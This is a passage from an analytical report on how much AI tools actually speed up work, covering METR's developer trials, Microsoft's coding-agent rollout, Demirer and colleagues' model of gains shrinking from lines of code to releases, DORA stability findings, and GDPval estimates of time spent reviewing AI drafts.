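It is harder to say how far off the estimates are. TFD (2026) looked for signs of the missing gains in the published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI saved 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. If half of all tasks were missing and resembled the best of those in the data, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD offers this as a rough exercise rather than a best guess, and it cannot reveal gains larger than any in the sample. Still, it suggests that the missing developers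 or tasks would have to be very different from those that remained to turn a 6% saving into a twofold speedup.

METR's two trials are consistent with experienced developers losing time with the AI of early 2025 and saving some by the end of that year. The evidence for this change is weak, and the 19% slowdown is not a reliable estimate for current tools.

#### What people believe about their own speed

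In the first trial, developers' beliefs about how much AI sped them up differed from the measured effect by about 40 percentage points, which is a strong reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them. However, the trial covered only 16 developers using tools from early 2025. According to METR, it is the only known study that both asked and timed the same people on the same measure. People may judge the speedup from agents more or less accurately, but no comparable measurement exists.

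Large self-reported gains still appear unreliable. In its 2026 survey of technical workers, METR examined seven people who had reported, on two or more questions, at least a tenfold increase in the value of their work. It could check the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. They may be better judges, or they may give that trial's result too much weight.

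Having an AI model estimate the time saved, instead of the worker, does not solve the problem. METR (2026) used transcripts of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions to estimate how long the same tasks would have taken without the tool, and found time savings of 1.5× to 13×. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

### Agentic tools in 2026

METR's newest experiment avoids the refusal problem by letting everyone use AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time for the same task, which was to make a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing AI model) run as fast as possible.

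People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8×. This result is easier to interpret than those of the earlier trials because participants could not choose tasks that suited them and the comparison holds quality fixed, at least as far as the script's running time measures it. It also counts only active human time, which removes the confusion over hours when an agent works alone.

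The 1.8× speedup compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so if Opus 4.6 already made people faster than working without AI, the total speedup from Fable 5 is larger. The experiment was a pilot on a single task that was unusually easy to check, since anyone can test a change to the script by running it and seeing how long it takes. A task whose success depends on a client's opinion would probably leave more for the person to do. The experiment counted only the time people spent working, so it doesn't show how much sooner the work was finished.

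Even so, the finding is some evidence against the strong claim. A person took part in every run, and a better model still cut the human time needed to reach the same result by 45%. In the terms of Amdahl's law, better AI reduced the human share of this task, so that share was not a fixed limit on the gains.

The largest study of agents in ordinary work comes from Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined the company's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two agents that developers direct by typing instructions in a text window. Engineers who began using them in early January 2026 merged 24% more pull requests per day over the next 115 days than they would have otherwise (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). They already had older versions of Copilot, including its chat and code completion, so this increase was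 in addition to any gain from those tools.

Microsoft did not assign the agents at random, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues had to estimate what the adopters would have produced without them. They based the estimate on the output of engineers who never adopted either tool, using 15 months of earlier records to learn how the two groups' output usually moved together. This method accounts for events that affected everyone, such as holidays, but not for events that affected only the adopters, such as a project that needed many small changes that spring. When they reran the analysis as if the agents had arrived in October 2025, they found a change of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%, so the adopters had not already been pulling ahead.

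Comparing each engineer's own weeks gives a wider range. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they did not use one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. The 50% is not a reliable estimate of the effect of full use, because a week with a lot of coding to do will produce both more agent use and more pull requests. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat this pattern as an association rather than an effect.

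They also checked whether the gain lasted. An earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects, by He and colleagues, had found a gain that disappeared by the third month. At Microsoft the estimate was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April. The intervals overlap widely, so the fall may be noise, or the gain may have been slowly shrinking, and four months is too short to tell which.

Engineers' accounts of their work help explain how the gain arose while people stayed involved. One senior developer said that a coding assignment often took 5–10 clarifying prompts and several more to report errors, with each round lasting 10–15 minutes. That could easily take longer than writing the code by hand, but the developer reviewed other people's code or sat in meetings while waiting. Overlapping steps in this way can raise output even if no single task finishes sooner, and a trial that timed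 one task at a time would miss that gain.

Colleagues usually review a pull request before it is merged, so the 24% gain at Microsoft remained after at least one human step beyond the author's own work. The researchers did not record how long reviewers spent or whether the code was as good as before, and splitting the same work into smaller pull requests would also raise the count. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns the maker of Copilot CLI, and they acknowledge that this may have shaped their questions and interpretation.

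A small randomised trial suggests why the quality of what people hand over deserves more attention. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. Those with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they understood their own code less well. When everyone then had to extend the program without the agent, most of its advantage disappeared. The students had limited experience and the agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by 2026, so the size of the effect may differ for professionals with current tools.

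### Where the measurements stop

For single tasks, this evidence contradicts the claim that human involvement generally cancels the benefit of AI. Gains for writers, support agents and developers ranged from a few per cent to more than a twofold speedup while a person remained responsible for the result, and they also appeared outside the laboratory. METR's first trial shows that AI can also slow people down, but a slowdown on some tasks with one generation of tools does not establish a general rule, and METR's later results suggest a speedup.

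The evidence is much weaker on whether those gains reach final output. Noy and Zhang's writers handed their documents to graders, not to readers who had to act on them, and nobody had to maintain the web servers that Peng and colleagues' developers wrote. The Microsoft study follows the workflow further than most, but only until code is merged, not until customers receive it. Gains can shrink after that point, as they did between code and releases in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study of 100,000 GitHub developers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same problem across 718 firms. AI made engineers more productive at coding, but not all of the gain reached the software the firms produced. After the firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and sent more changes back for revision.

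## How gains shrink between writing code and releasing software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured output at six points between the first line of code and the published program, so they could see where gains shrank and by how much. They have strong evidence that gains shrink, but less direct evidence that human steps are the reason.

### From a line of code to a release

Developers write lines of code in files. They record a set of related changes as a commit, which they can later undo. They then submit one or more commits as a pull request, which colleagues can merge into the project's main version. Each project has its own repository on GitHub, a website where developers store code and work on it together. From time to time, the project's owners publish a release, a numbered version for people to use, usually with a list of changes.

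The study covers three generations of AI tools: autocomplete (such as the original GitHub Copilot of 2022), interactive agents and autonomous agents. Interactive agents edit several files and run tests while the developer watches and approves the changes. Autonomous agents work on a whole task alone and then submit a pull request. Some products, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can work in either mode.

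### How much of a gain reaches the next stage

In Demirer and colleagues' model, every stage after the first combines two inputs. One is the output of the previous stage, and the other is the effort of turning that output into something larger. Combining commits into a pull request, for example, takes review, coordination and design decisions. A person or AI can supply this effort, but AI's output counts only as far as a person reviews it:

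usable AI output = min(a, φh)

In this formula, a is the amount AI produces, h is the time people spend reviewing it, and φ (phi) is the amount they can review per hour. Suppose an agent writes 20 changes, and a developer has two hours to review them and can review four an hour. Only eight changes count, even if the agent writes 200. If the changes were good enough for the developer to review eight an hour, 16 would count. With full automation, φ is infinite and nobody needs to review anything.

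The next question is what happens when AI multiplies the output of one stage by a factor A while people's effort at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage then rises by this factor:

gain at the next stage = [θA^ρ + 1 − θ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Theta (θ) is how strongly a stage responds to the one before it. If θ is 0.5, a 1% rise in commits raises pull requests by about 0.5%. Sigma (σ) is again the elasticity of substitution, here between the previous stage's output and the effort at the current stage.

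Suppose σ = 0.25, θ = 0.5, and AI multiplies the earlier stage's output by 2.8. Then ρ is −3, and 2.8 to the power of −3 is about 0.046. Halving that and adding 0.5 gives 0.523, which raised to the power of −1/3 is 1.24. A 180% gain has become a 24% gain after one stage. If the earlier stage became infinitely productive, the first term would vanish and the result would be 0.5 to the power of −1/3, or 1.26. That is a 26% gain, so the 2.8-fold increase already provides almost all of the possible benefit.

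For any elasticity σ below 1, the limit is (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)). With θ at 0.5, the limit rises from 1.26× when σ is 0.25 to 2× when σ is 0.5 and 8× when σ is 0.75.

The 1.26× is exactly half the 2.52× that Cunningham's formula gives for the same elasticity and a job split evenly in two. Cunningham assumes the worker moves the time AI saves into the other half of the job, which doubles the effort there. Demirer and colleagues hold effort on later steps fixed because they could not write down a simple solution for a developer who reallocates time. Their formula best describes a team whose reviewers are already fully occupied and get no help from colleagues who now write code faster.

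The formula also shows why it matters where a tool enters the process. With the same values of σ and θ, a 2.8× gain shrinks to 1.24× after passing through one stage and to about 1.10× after two. A tool that directly raised the later stage's output by 30% would do more than one that made the earlier stage infinitely fast. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so its gains must pass through five more stages before release. An autonomous agent can open a pull request itself, leaving two stages.

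### What happened to developers who adopted AI

Demirer and colleagues measured these gains by combining GitHub's public records with confidential Microsoft data on who used Copilot and when. They identified users of other tools from traces in public code, such as the file where developers keep instructions for Claude Code.

They paired each adopter with a developer who had not visibly adopted any of the tools, had opened a pull request at the same time the year before, and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding weeks. They went back a year because developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately, which would have hidden part of the effect. For each pair, they compared how far each developer's weekly output had moved from its earlier average. The table shows the results for weeks 21–30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimentation had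 passed.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | About 17 times as many |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | +30% |

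Commits rose about 40% with autocomplete and a cumulative 140% once interactive agents were added. Autonomous agents raised pull requests more than commits, as the model predicts for tools that open pull requests themselves.

The combined column adds up separate estimates for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and people who adopted agents in 2025, so it does not measure what happened to developers who went from no AI to all three tools. The 30% for releases also includes no separate contribution from autonomous agents, because Demirer and colleagues could not divide a project's releases between the agent and the people working on it.

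#### Averages that hide differences between developers

These percentages are averages of each developer's own change. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. This matters because less active developers gained far more. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Among the tenth of developers who had changed the most lines before adoption, the number of lines changed fell by 3%. The 741% average therefore greatly overstates the growth in total code.

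The release figure also comes from a smaller group, about 14,000 of the 121,000 agent adoptions. Demirer and colleagues had to drop everyone whose projects had published nothing in the weeks before adoption, because a percentage change cannot be calculated from zero. Developers with recent releases are probably more active than average, and active developers gained less at every stage, so some of the fall from 180% to 30% may come from comparing different people. Comparing commits and releases within the smaller group would show how much. The exclusion also means that the study misses people whose first release came after they started using AI.

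Results also differ between tools. Adopters of Claude Code published 29% more releases, with a standard error of 6 points. The gain in releases was 1.3% for Copilot's interactive agent and 0.2% for Codex, and neither is distinguishable from zero. Codex adopters' human-authored commits still rose by 94%. The Codex result fits the strong claim, but the Claude Code result contradicts it. The tools attracted different kinds of developers, so the tools themselves may not explain the gap.

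#### Comparison with tools that contain no AI

Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, in which case the extra work would have happened anyway. Demirer and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis for two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs to run). Commits rose sharply after developers adopted either product, but the rise faded within about five weeks. After 21–30 weeks, the rise was 14% for GitHub Pro, which was not statistically significant, and 23% for Docker. Even if busy periods explained the whole Docker effect, subtracting it from the 109% gain for interactive agents would leave about 86%.

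The same test raises a doubt about the shrinkage, because a steep fall from lines of code to releases also occurs without AI. Docker adopters changed 183% more lines of code but published only 12% more releases. For autocomplete, the figures were 228% and 10%. Docker's effects on files, pull requests and releases were all at least as large as those of autocomplete. Any surge in code may run into the same slow steps later on, which would support the model. But lines of code may instead rise easily whenever people start something new, while releases respond little to anything.

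### The estimate of 0.25

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete helps at only one stage. They took the 228% rise in lines as given and fitted θ and σ to the gains at the other five stages, assuming that both values were the same at every stage. The best fit was θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25. The table compares the measured gains with the gains calculated from these values. The calculations for interactive agents are based on the assumption that they, too, only help people write lines.

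| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Interactive agents, measured | Interactive agents, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | Taken as given | +741% | Taken as given |
| Files | +51% | +54% | +187% | +58% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +20% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +26% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | +9% |

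With these values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5%. If AI could only write code, the strong claim would be nearly true for software. But interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the formula's limit. Demirer and colleagues infer that these agents also help at later stages, for example by summarising changes for the reviewer. If so, the limit rises as AI takes on more of the process.

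The model fits the autocomplete figures well, but it uses two adjustable numbers to fit only five gains. Its low elasticity depends mainly on the drop from a 228% gain in lines to a 51% gain in files. If the calculation starts from files instead, an elasticity of 1 with θ at 0.7 gives gains of 33%, 22%, 15% and 10% at the remaining stages, compared with measured gains of 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. This matches about as well as the published fit, but an elasticity of 1 implies no limit on the gains.

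The model's account of human effort is also least convincing for the drop from lines to files. A developer who adds 300 lines to an existing file has changed one file, as has a developer who adds ten. Lines can therefore grow faster than files even when nobody has to review or coordinate anything. The Muratbuffalo blog's review of the study (2026) makes a related objection, that software development is not a conveyor belt and a single commit often changes fifty files. Files and commits are partly different ways of counting the same work.

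Demirer and colleagues call their production function highly stylised and their estimate of 0.25 suggestive. The results give good reason to think that code and later human effort are complements, but the estimate is much too uncertain to use as a constant in forecasts.

The same blog applies Amdahl's law to the results and reaches a conclusion that looks more exact. It treats the rise in commits as the speedup on the part of the work that AI accelerates, and the rise in releases as the overall speedup. On that basis, AI appears to accelerate about 35% of the work for autocomplete, 32% for interactive agents and 36% for all the tools together, which would limit the overall gain to roughly 1.54× however fast AI became. The blog describes this as plausible because developers spend perhaps 20–40% of their week writing code.

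The near-constant 35% depends on using commits to measure the speedup. If the speedup is measured by the increase in lines of code instead, the same calculation gives 13% for autocomplete, 19% for interactive agents and about 24% for all tools. Both sets of figures also use output counts in place of time measurements. The calculation therefore doesn't establish a ceiling of 1.54×.

### Whether lines, commits and releases measure output fairly

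AI writes longer code than people do, which inflates the increase in lines, but Demirer and colleagues give two reasons why this cannot fully explain the shrinking gains. First, longer code does not by itself create more commits, pull requests or releases, and gains also shrink between those stages. Second, gains shrink in the same way with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The second reason is weaker because developers may still accept suggestions that are wordier than what they would have typed.

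Commit counts could also be inflated if agents commit their work more often than people do. Demirer and colleagues point out that this would make the drop in gains from lines to commits look smaller than it is. But it would make the drop from commits to releases, the comparison in their headline result, look larger. They found no decrease in the average number of lines per commit, which suggests that developers are not simply splitting the same work into smaller commits. But if the commits also contain padding, lines per commit could stay high while the useful content fell.

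Releases are closer to what users receive, but they are a coarse measure. For each week, the study counts how many of a developer's recent projects published at least one release. Two releases of the same project in a week count once, and a major new version counts the same as a small correction. A project that already publishes every week cannot show any increase. If AI lets a team put twice as many features into each monthly release, the count stays the same despite the gain. The count can also overstate gains, because a release that only repairs a fault in the previous one counts as additional output.

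Many programs also never have a GitHub release. A company that runs a website may update it several times a day without publishing a numbered version. Counting releases therefore works much better for software that people download and install than for online services.

#### What public repositories leave out

The study covers only public code. Using internal GitHub data for November 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that their method identified 24% of the people who used autonomous agents, because the rest used them only on private projects. Those it did identify did 73% of their work with these agents in public. The results are therefore fairly complete for those developers but may not apply to the other three-quarters, many of whom presumably write software for an employer.

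Paid teams could lose more of the gain than open-source developers do, because they need approvals from managers, security staff or customers, or they could lose less if their employer pays reviewers to keep up. Chen and Stratton's results for firms point in the same direction as the public data. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* describes a similar pattern among companies whose data Faros AI collects. Developers who used AI completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but their organisations' delivery measures did not improve. Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it has an interest in showing such gaps.

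At Spotify, the gain extended at least as far as merged code. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the company more than doubled the number of changes it merged each month. Spotify then reviewed its quality controls and changed how it tests software, monitors it for faults and reverses bad updates. The doubling shows that people can keep merging code at a much higher rate than before, but it does not measure how much listeners benefited.

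### More apps but no more use

If AI helps developers finish more software, more of it should reach the public. Demirer and colleagues checked this in four marketplaces, using repeated snapshots to include apps the stores later removed.

| Marketplace | New products per month before agents | New products per month in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 from 2023 to early 2025 | About 100,000 |
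| Google Play | About 42,000 in January 2025, after years of decline | About 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | About 5,000 in 2023 | About 13,000 |
| SourceForge (mainly desktop software) | A few hundred at most | No acceleration |

Growth in the Chrome store began in 2024, before agents became widely available. Demirer and colleagues suggest that earlier AI tools may have been enough for browser extensions, which are simpler than phone apps. The marketplace figures have no comparison group, so other causes, such as customer demand for products with AI in them, may have contributed to the increases.

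The additional apps did not increase total use. Demirer and colleagues added up the downloads of each month's new apps over the following three months. For Apple's store, which doesn't publish downloads, they counted ratings instead. The totals for Apple and Google Play were about the same in 2025 as in 2024. The total for Chrome fell, but it had already been falling. They had no comparable measure for SourceForge.

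A larger share of new apps also attracted very few users. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the new apps are not better suited to people's needs, since apps that were would have attracted at least a modest audience.

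The figures don't fully support that conclusion. If the number of new Apple apps doubled while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise by a third. If total use stayed the same, more apps would be sharing the same audience, as would also happen if some people switched to apps that suited them better. The data do rule out a large rise in total use during the first three months, and they show that a typical new app reaches fewer people.

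Three months may also be too short. People take time to discover new software, and developers usually improve an app after seeing how the first customers use it. The data end in May 2026, so even the oldest apps built with agents had been available for little more than a year.

### Human bottleneck or weak demand

The app stores raise a problem for the whole interpretation because people have limited time and attention, and cannot use twice as many apps just because developers make twice as many. If demand for software limits output, faster review would not help. Low quality would have a similar effect. AI makes it easier to finish projects that developers would previously have abandoned as not worth the effort, and these are likely to attract fewer users than the projects they would have finished anyway.

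The same doubt applies to the results for individual developers. The owner of a small open-source library may publish twice a year because users dislike frequent updates. AI could triple the amount of code in that project without changing the number of releases, even if the owner had plenty of free time. Demirer and colleagues did not measure how many hours people spent reviewing code or how long finished work waited, so their data cannot be used to tell this owner from one who is overwhelmed.

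Records of unfinished work could help distinguish between the two explanations. If reviewers are the bottleneck, work should pile up in front of them. If demand is the limit, reviewers should have time to spare and projects should stop producing more. Evidence in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) fits the first explanation better. This newsletter from CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests on new code, draws on 22 million test runs from August 2026. Daily activity on feature branches, the separate copies of a project in which developers try out changes, had grown 40% since the first quarter, but most teams were not delivering faster. Tests had become quicker, and the main versions of projects were failing them less often than at the start of the year, so slow or failing tests are unlikely to explain why delivery had not sped up.

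CircleCI sells tools for this part of the process, and the number of branches is only an indirect sign of waiting work, since developers may also open branches to try out ideas they never intend to finish. Still, weak demand alone does not easily explain a growing stock of started work, because developers who saw no demand would have less reason to start it.

Both limits probably apply, at different points. Human effort is a good explanation for the losses between commits and merged code, where someone must read each change. After release, users' attention matters more, and improving the developers' workflow would not remove that limit. The losses between merged code and release could come from either limit.

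These losses may not be permanent. Demirer told Eastwood that the results reflect workflows designed before AI. The tools also improved during the study. Among people who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch, the gain in commits levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Autocomplete's underlying model did not change during the period, and its earlier adopters showed no such rise. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 30% gain in releases, measured with the tools of 2025, could be too low for those of late 2026.

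### Delivery speed and stability

A count of releases also doesn't measure how well the released software works. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has surveyed software teams about this for years. It divides its measures into throughput (how quickly and how often teams deliver changes) and instability (how often those changes fail or need unplanned repairs) (DORA, 2026).

According to a summary by andygauge, DORA found in 2024 that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability, although developers reported being 2.1% more productive. DORA's next report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), drew on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of interviews and other qualitative material (Google Cloud, 2025). The result for throughput had reversed. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*,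 summarised the finding as higher throughput, "but often at the cost of stability if your foundation isn't solid".

The reversal counts against the strong claim, because people were still reviewing and approving code in 2025 while teams that used more AI delivered more. But it doesn't prove that AI caused the change, because DORA compares teams that use AI to different degrees, and well-run teams may both adopt AI sooner and deliver faster. DORA also relies on self-reports, which METR's first trial gave reason to distrust. Its finding that more than 80% of respondents believe AI has made them more productive is therefore weak evidence of a gain.

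Its findings on instability are harder to dismiss as wishful thinking, because enthusiastic users would be expected to report the opposite. They also suggest a flaw in the model's assumption that AI output is worthless until someone reviews it. A team under pressure can release code that nobody has read properly, which increases the number of releases but leads to failures and repairs later. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this order of events was to be expected, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

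If so, some of the apparent gain at release comes at the expense of later work. Suppose a team goes from ten releases a month to thirteen, but two of the extra three only correct mistakes in the others. Useful output has then risen by 10%, although the number of releases has risen by 30%. No published figure shows how often this happens, because Demirer and colleagues could not observe faults and DORA does not count releases by purpose.

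DORA's 2026 report estimates these costs in money, calling them a verification tax and an instability tax. According to InfoQ (2026), DORA describes the calculations as a "high-uncertainty estimate", so the method may be more useful than the amounts. The report argues that running AI models has become so much cheaper that most of the cost of adopting AI now comes from checking its work, changing workflows and training staff. Baolin and Harvey reach a similar view in *Balancing AI tensions*, based on interviews with software engineers at large companies. AI made tasks easier to start and produced the first version of the code faster, but the engineers often spent the time saved auditing and verifying that code.

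## The time it takes to check AI output

An engineer who saves an hour of writing and then spends an hour checking the result has saved no time, so the gain from AI depends partly on how long checking takes. OpenAI published a detailed estimate for office work in October 2025, in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Experienced professionals in 44 occupations turned work they had done into test tasks, and the team released 220 of them. One task is to write an illustrated procedure for concierges who handle reservations at a private golf club (shown on the team's 2026 conference poster, also titled *GDPval*). Experts in each occupation then compared unlabeled work from AI models and a human expert.

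### Reviewing each draft and redoing the failures

The GDPval calculation uses four quantities:

- H is the time an expert needs to do the task without AI, which averaged 404 minutes.
- R is the time an expert needs to review a model's draft, which averaged 109 minutes.
- M is the time the model takes to produce the draft, about 4.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.
- w is the win rate, the share of drafts that graders preferred to the human expert's work. For GPT-5 it was 39%.

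Suppose the expert lets the model try once, reviews the draft, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is:

time with one try = M + R + (1 − w) × H

For GPT-5 this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 44 minutes less than the expert needs alone, a speedup of 1.12×.

The expert could also ask for another draft after each failure, and take over only after n failed tries:

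time with up to n tries = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)^n)/w + (1 − w)^n × H

The first part is the time spent producing and reviewing drafts. The second is the chance that all n drafts fail, multiplied by the time to do the task by hand. With no limit on the number of tries, the second part vanishes and the total approaches (M + R)/w. An expert using GPT-5 would then need 2.6 drafts and 291 minutes on average, a speedup of 1.39×.

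| Model | Win rate | Speedup on model time alone | One reviewed try | Repeated reviewed tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, which Lijo quotes, described frontier models as "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". That comparison leaves out the time and cost of human review. Ranking the models by drafting speed also misleads anyone who has to use their work, because GPT-4o wrote its drafts fastest but was the only one of the four that made the whole job slower.

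GPT-4o failed to save time because an expert has to review every draft, whether or not it is good. Trying the model once, then doing the task by hand if the draft isn't good enough, takes an average of M + R + (1 − w)H. Here M is the time the model takes to produce a draft, R is the time an expert takes to review it, w is the share of drafts that are good enough, and H is the time the expert takes to do the task alone. The total is less than H only if w exceeds (M + R)/H, which with these averages is about 27% for GPT-4o and 28% for GPT-5. Only 12.5% of GPT-4o's drafts were good enough. Below the threshold, trying again loses more time. An expert would need eight GPT-4o drafts on average to get a good one, and reviewing them would take more than twice as long as doing the task.

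The formula for repeated tries assumes that each new draft has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think this underestimates the model, because the expert can improve the prompt after seeing what went wrong and will probably review the second draft faster. But it may also overestimate the model, because a task the model has failed once is more likely to be one it can't do. Another try would then only add another review.

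### What better models change

These results are for models from 2024 and 2025. The *GDPval* poster reports that the best model in the updated results won or tied in about 74% of comparisons. Counting ties as successes seems reasonable, because an expert has no reason to redo a draft as good as their own work. The table recalculates the speedups for higher success rates, keeping review at 109 minutes and GPT-5's writing time at 4.5 minutes.

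| Success rate | One reviewed try | Repeated reviewed tries |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 1.12× | 1.39× |
| 74% (best on the poster) | 1.85× | 2.6× |
| 90% | 2.6× | 3.2× |
| 100% | 3.56× | 3.56× |

If every draft gets the same review, even a perfect model speeds up the work only about 3.6×. If that model also wrote instantly, the limit would be the time the task takes without AI divided by the review time, which is 404/109, or 3.7×. This is Amdahl's law, with review as the part that AI doesn't speed up. Raising the model's success rate from 39% to 90% would still more than double the speedup, even with a person reading every draft.

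*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) found a smaller gain in an experiment on the same 220 tasks. It compared the recorded times of experts who worked alone with those of experts who used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 in a chat window. The time with AI included prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Experts with AI took about 23% less time, a speedup of 1.3×, with occupations weighted by their importance to the economy.

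The experts with AI also seem to have produced better work. Output from another AI model, GLM 5.2, matched or beat their work only about half as often as it matched or beat the work of experts without AI. The experts with AI may therefore have used some of the time they could have saved to improve their work. The GDPval formula instead assumes that the expert stops as soon as a draft is good enough. The comparison is imperfect because different people worked in the two conditions and an AI model judged the quality. That judge agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 comparisons checked.

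High success rates on GDPval may also overstate how ready a model is for a particular office. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

### How firm the limit of 3.6× is

The low speedup for GPT-5 depends heavily on the assumption that an expert redoes every rejected task from scratch. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to a human's. They most often rated the draft acceptable but weaker than the human's, and in 23% of ratings they preferred the model's version. Only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If an expert redid only that 29% of the losing drafts, the share of tasks to redo would fall from 61% to about 18%.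 Trying the model once per task would then give a speedup of about 2.2×, but the office would have to accept some work worse than its own expert's.

Lijo gives a range because the time needed to fix a failed draft is uncertain. The speedup for GPT-5 with one try lies between 1.12×, if failed drafts need a full redo, and 3.56×, if fixing them takes no time.

Using averages pushes the estimate the other way. GPT-5 and the other models won most often on tasks under two hours and less often as tasks got longer. The tasks an expert has to redo are therefore longer than average and take more time to redo than the formula allows.

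The 109 minutes is also an imperfect measure of review time. It comes from graders who ranked two or more pieces of work and explained their choices, which probably takes longer than reading one draft. But the graders weren't accountable for mistakes in the work, so they may have spent less time on it than a real reviewer would. If a proper review took half as long, the limit would rise to 6.8×.

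The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to explain the task to the model. GDPval prompts contain all the context a model needs, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length. In an office, someone has to write that context down. If this took 30 minutes that an unaided expert would not have spent, the limit would fall from 3.6× to 2.8×.

Patwardhan and colleagues point out that supervisors often review human work too, and that their comparison ignores this. Suppose a supervisor would spend 109 minutes reviewing the expert's own work, so that the job takes 513 minutes without AI. If the expert's review of the AI draft replaces the supervisor's review, GPT-5's speedup with one try rises to 1.20× and the limit to 4.5×. If the supervisor still reviews the result, the speedup falls to 1.09× and the limit to 2.3×. An organisation that adds a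 check for AI without removing an old one can therefore lose much of the potential gain.

The formula treats serious mistakes like any other failure and leaves out the harm they can do. This is correct only if the reviewer always catches them. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts, or nearly 2% of all its drafts, as catastrophic, for example because they insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis.

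### How long a worker should check

Lijo models a reviewer who can miss errors. A draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, finding it takes κ (kappa) minutes on average, and the chance of having found it after V minutes of checking is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Each further minute of checking is therefore less likely to reveal the error than the one before. Fixing an error once it is found takes r minutes. An error that the reviewer misses takes up c minutes of someone's time later.

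In Lijo's example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten minutes to fix, and causes 600 minutes of later work if it escapes. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the first minute of checking has about a 2% chance of finding one. Finding it would save 590 minutes, so that first minute saves nearly 12 minutes of later work on average. By the thirteenth minute, the chance that the draft has an error the worker hasn't found has fallen to about 0.85%. Another minute of checking then saves only about one minute of later work, so the worker should stop.

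In general, a worker should stop when the remaining chance of an undiscovered error falls to this level:

stopping level = κ/(c − r)

The best checking time is κ × ln(q ÷ stopping level), where ln is the natural logarithm. If q is below the stopping level, checking isn't worth the time. The table applies the formula to Lijo's values.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Finished work with an error |
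|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

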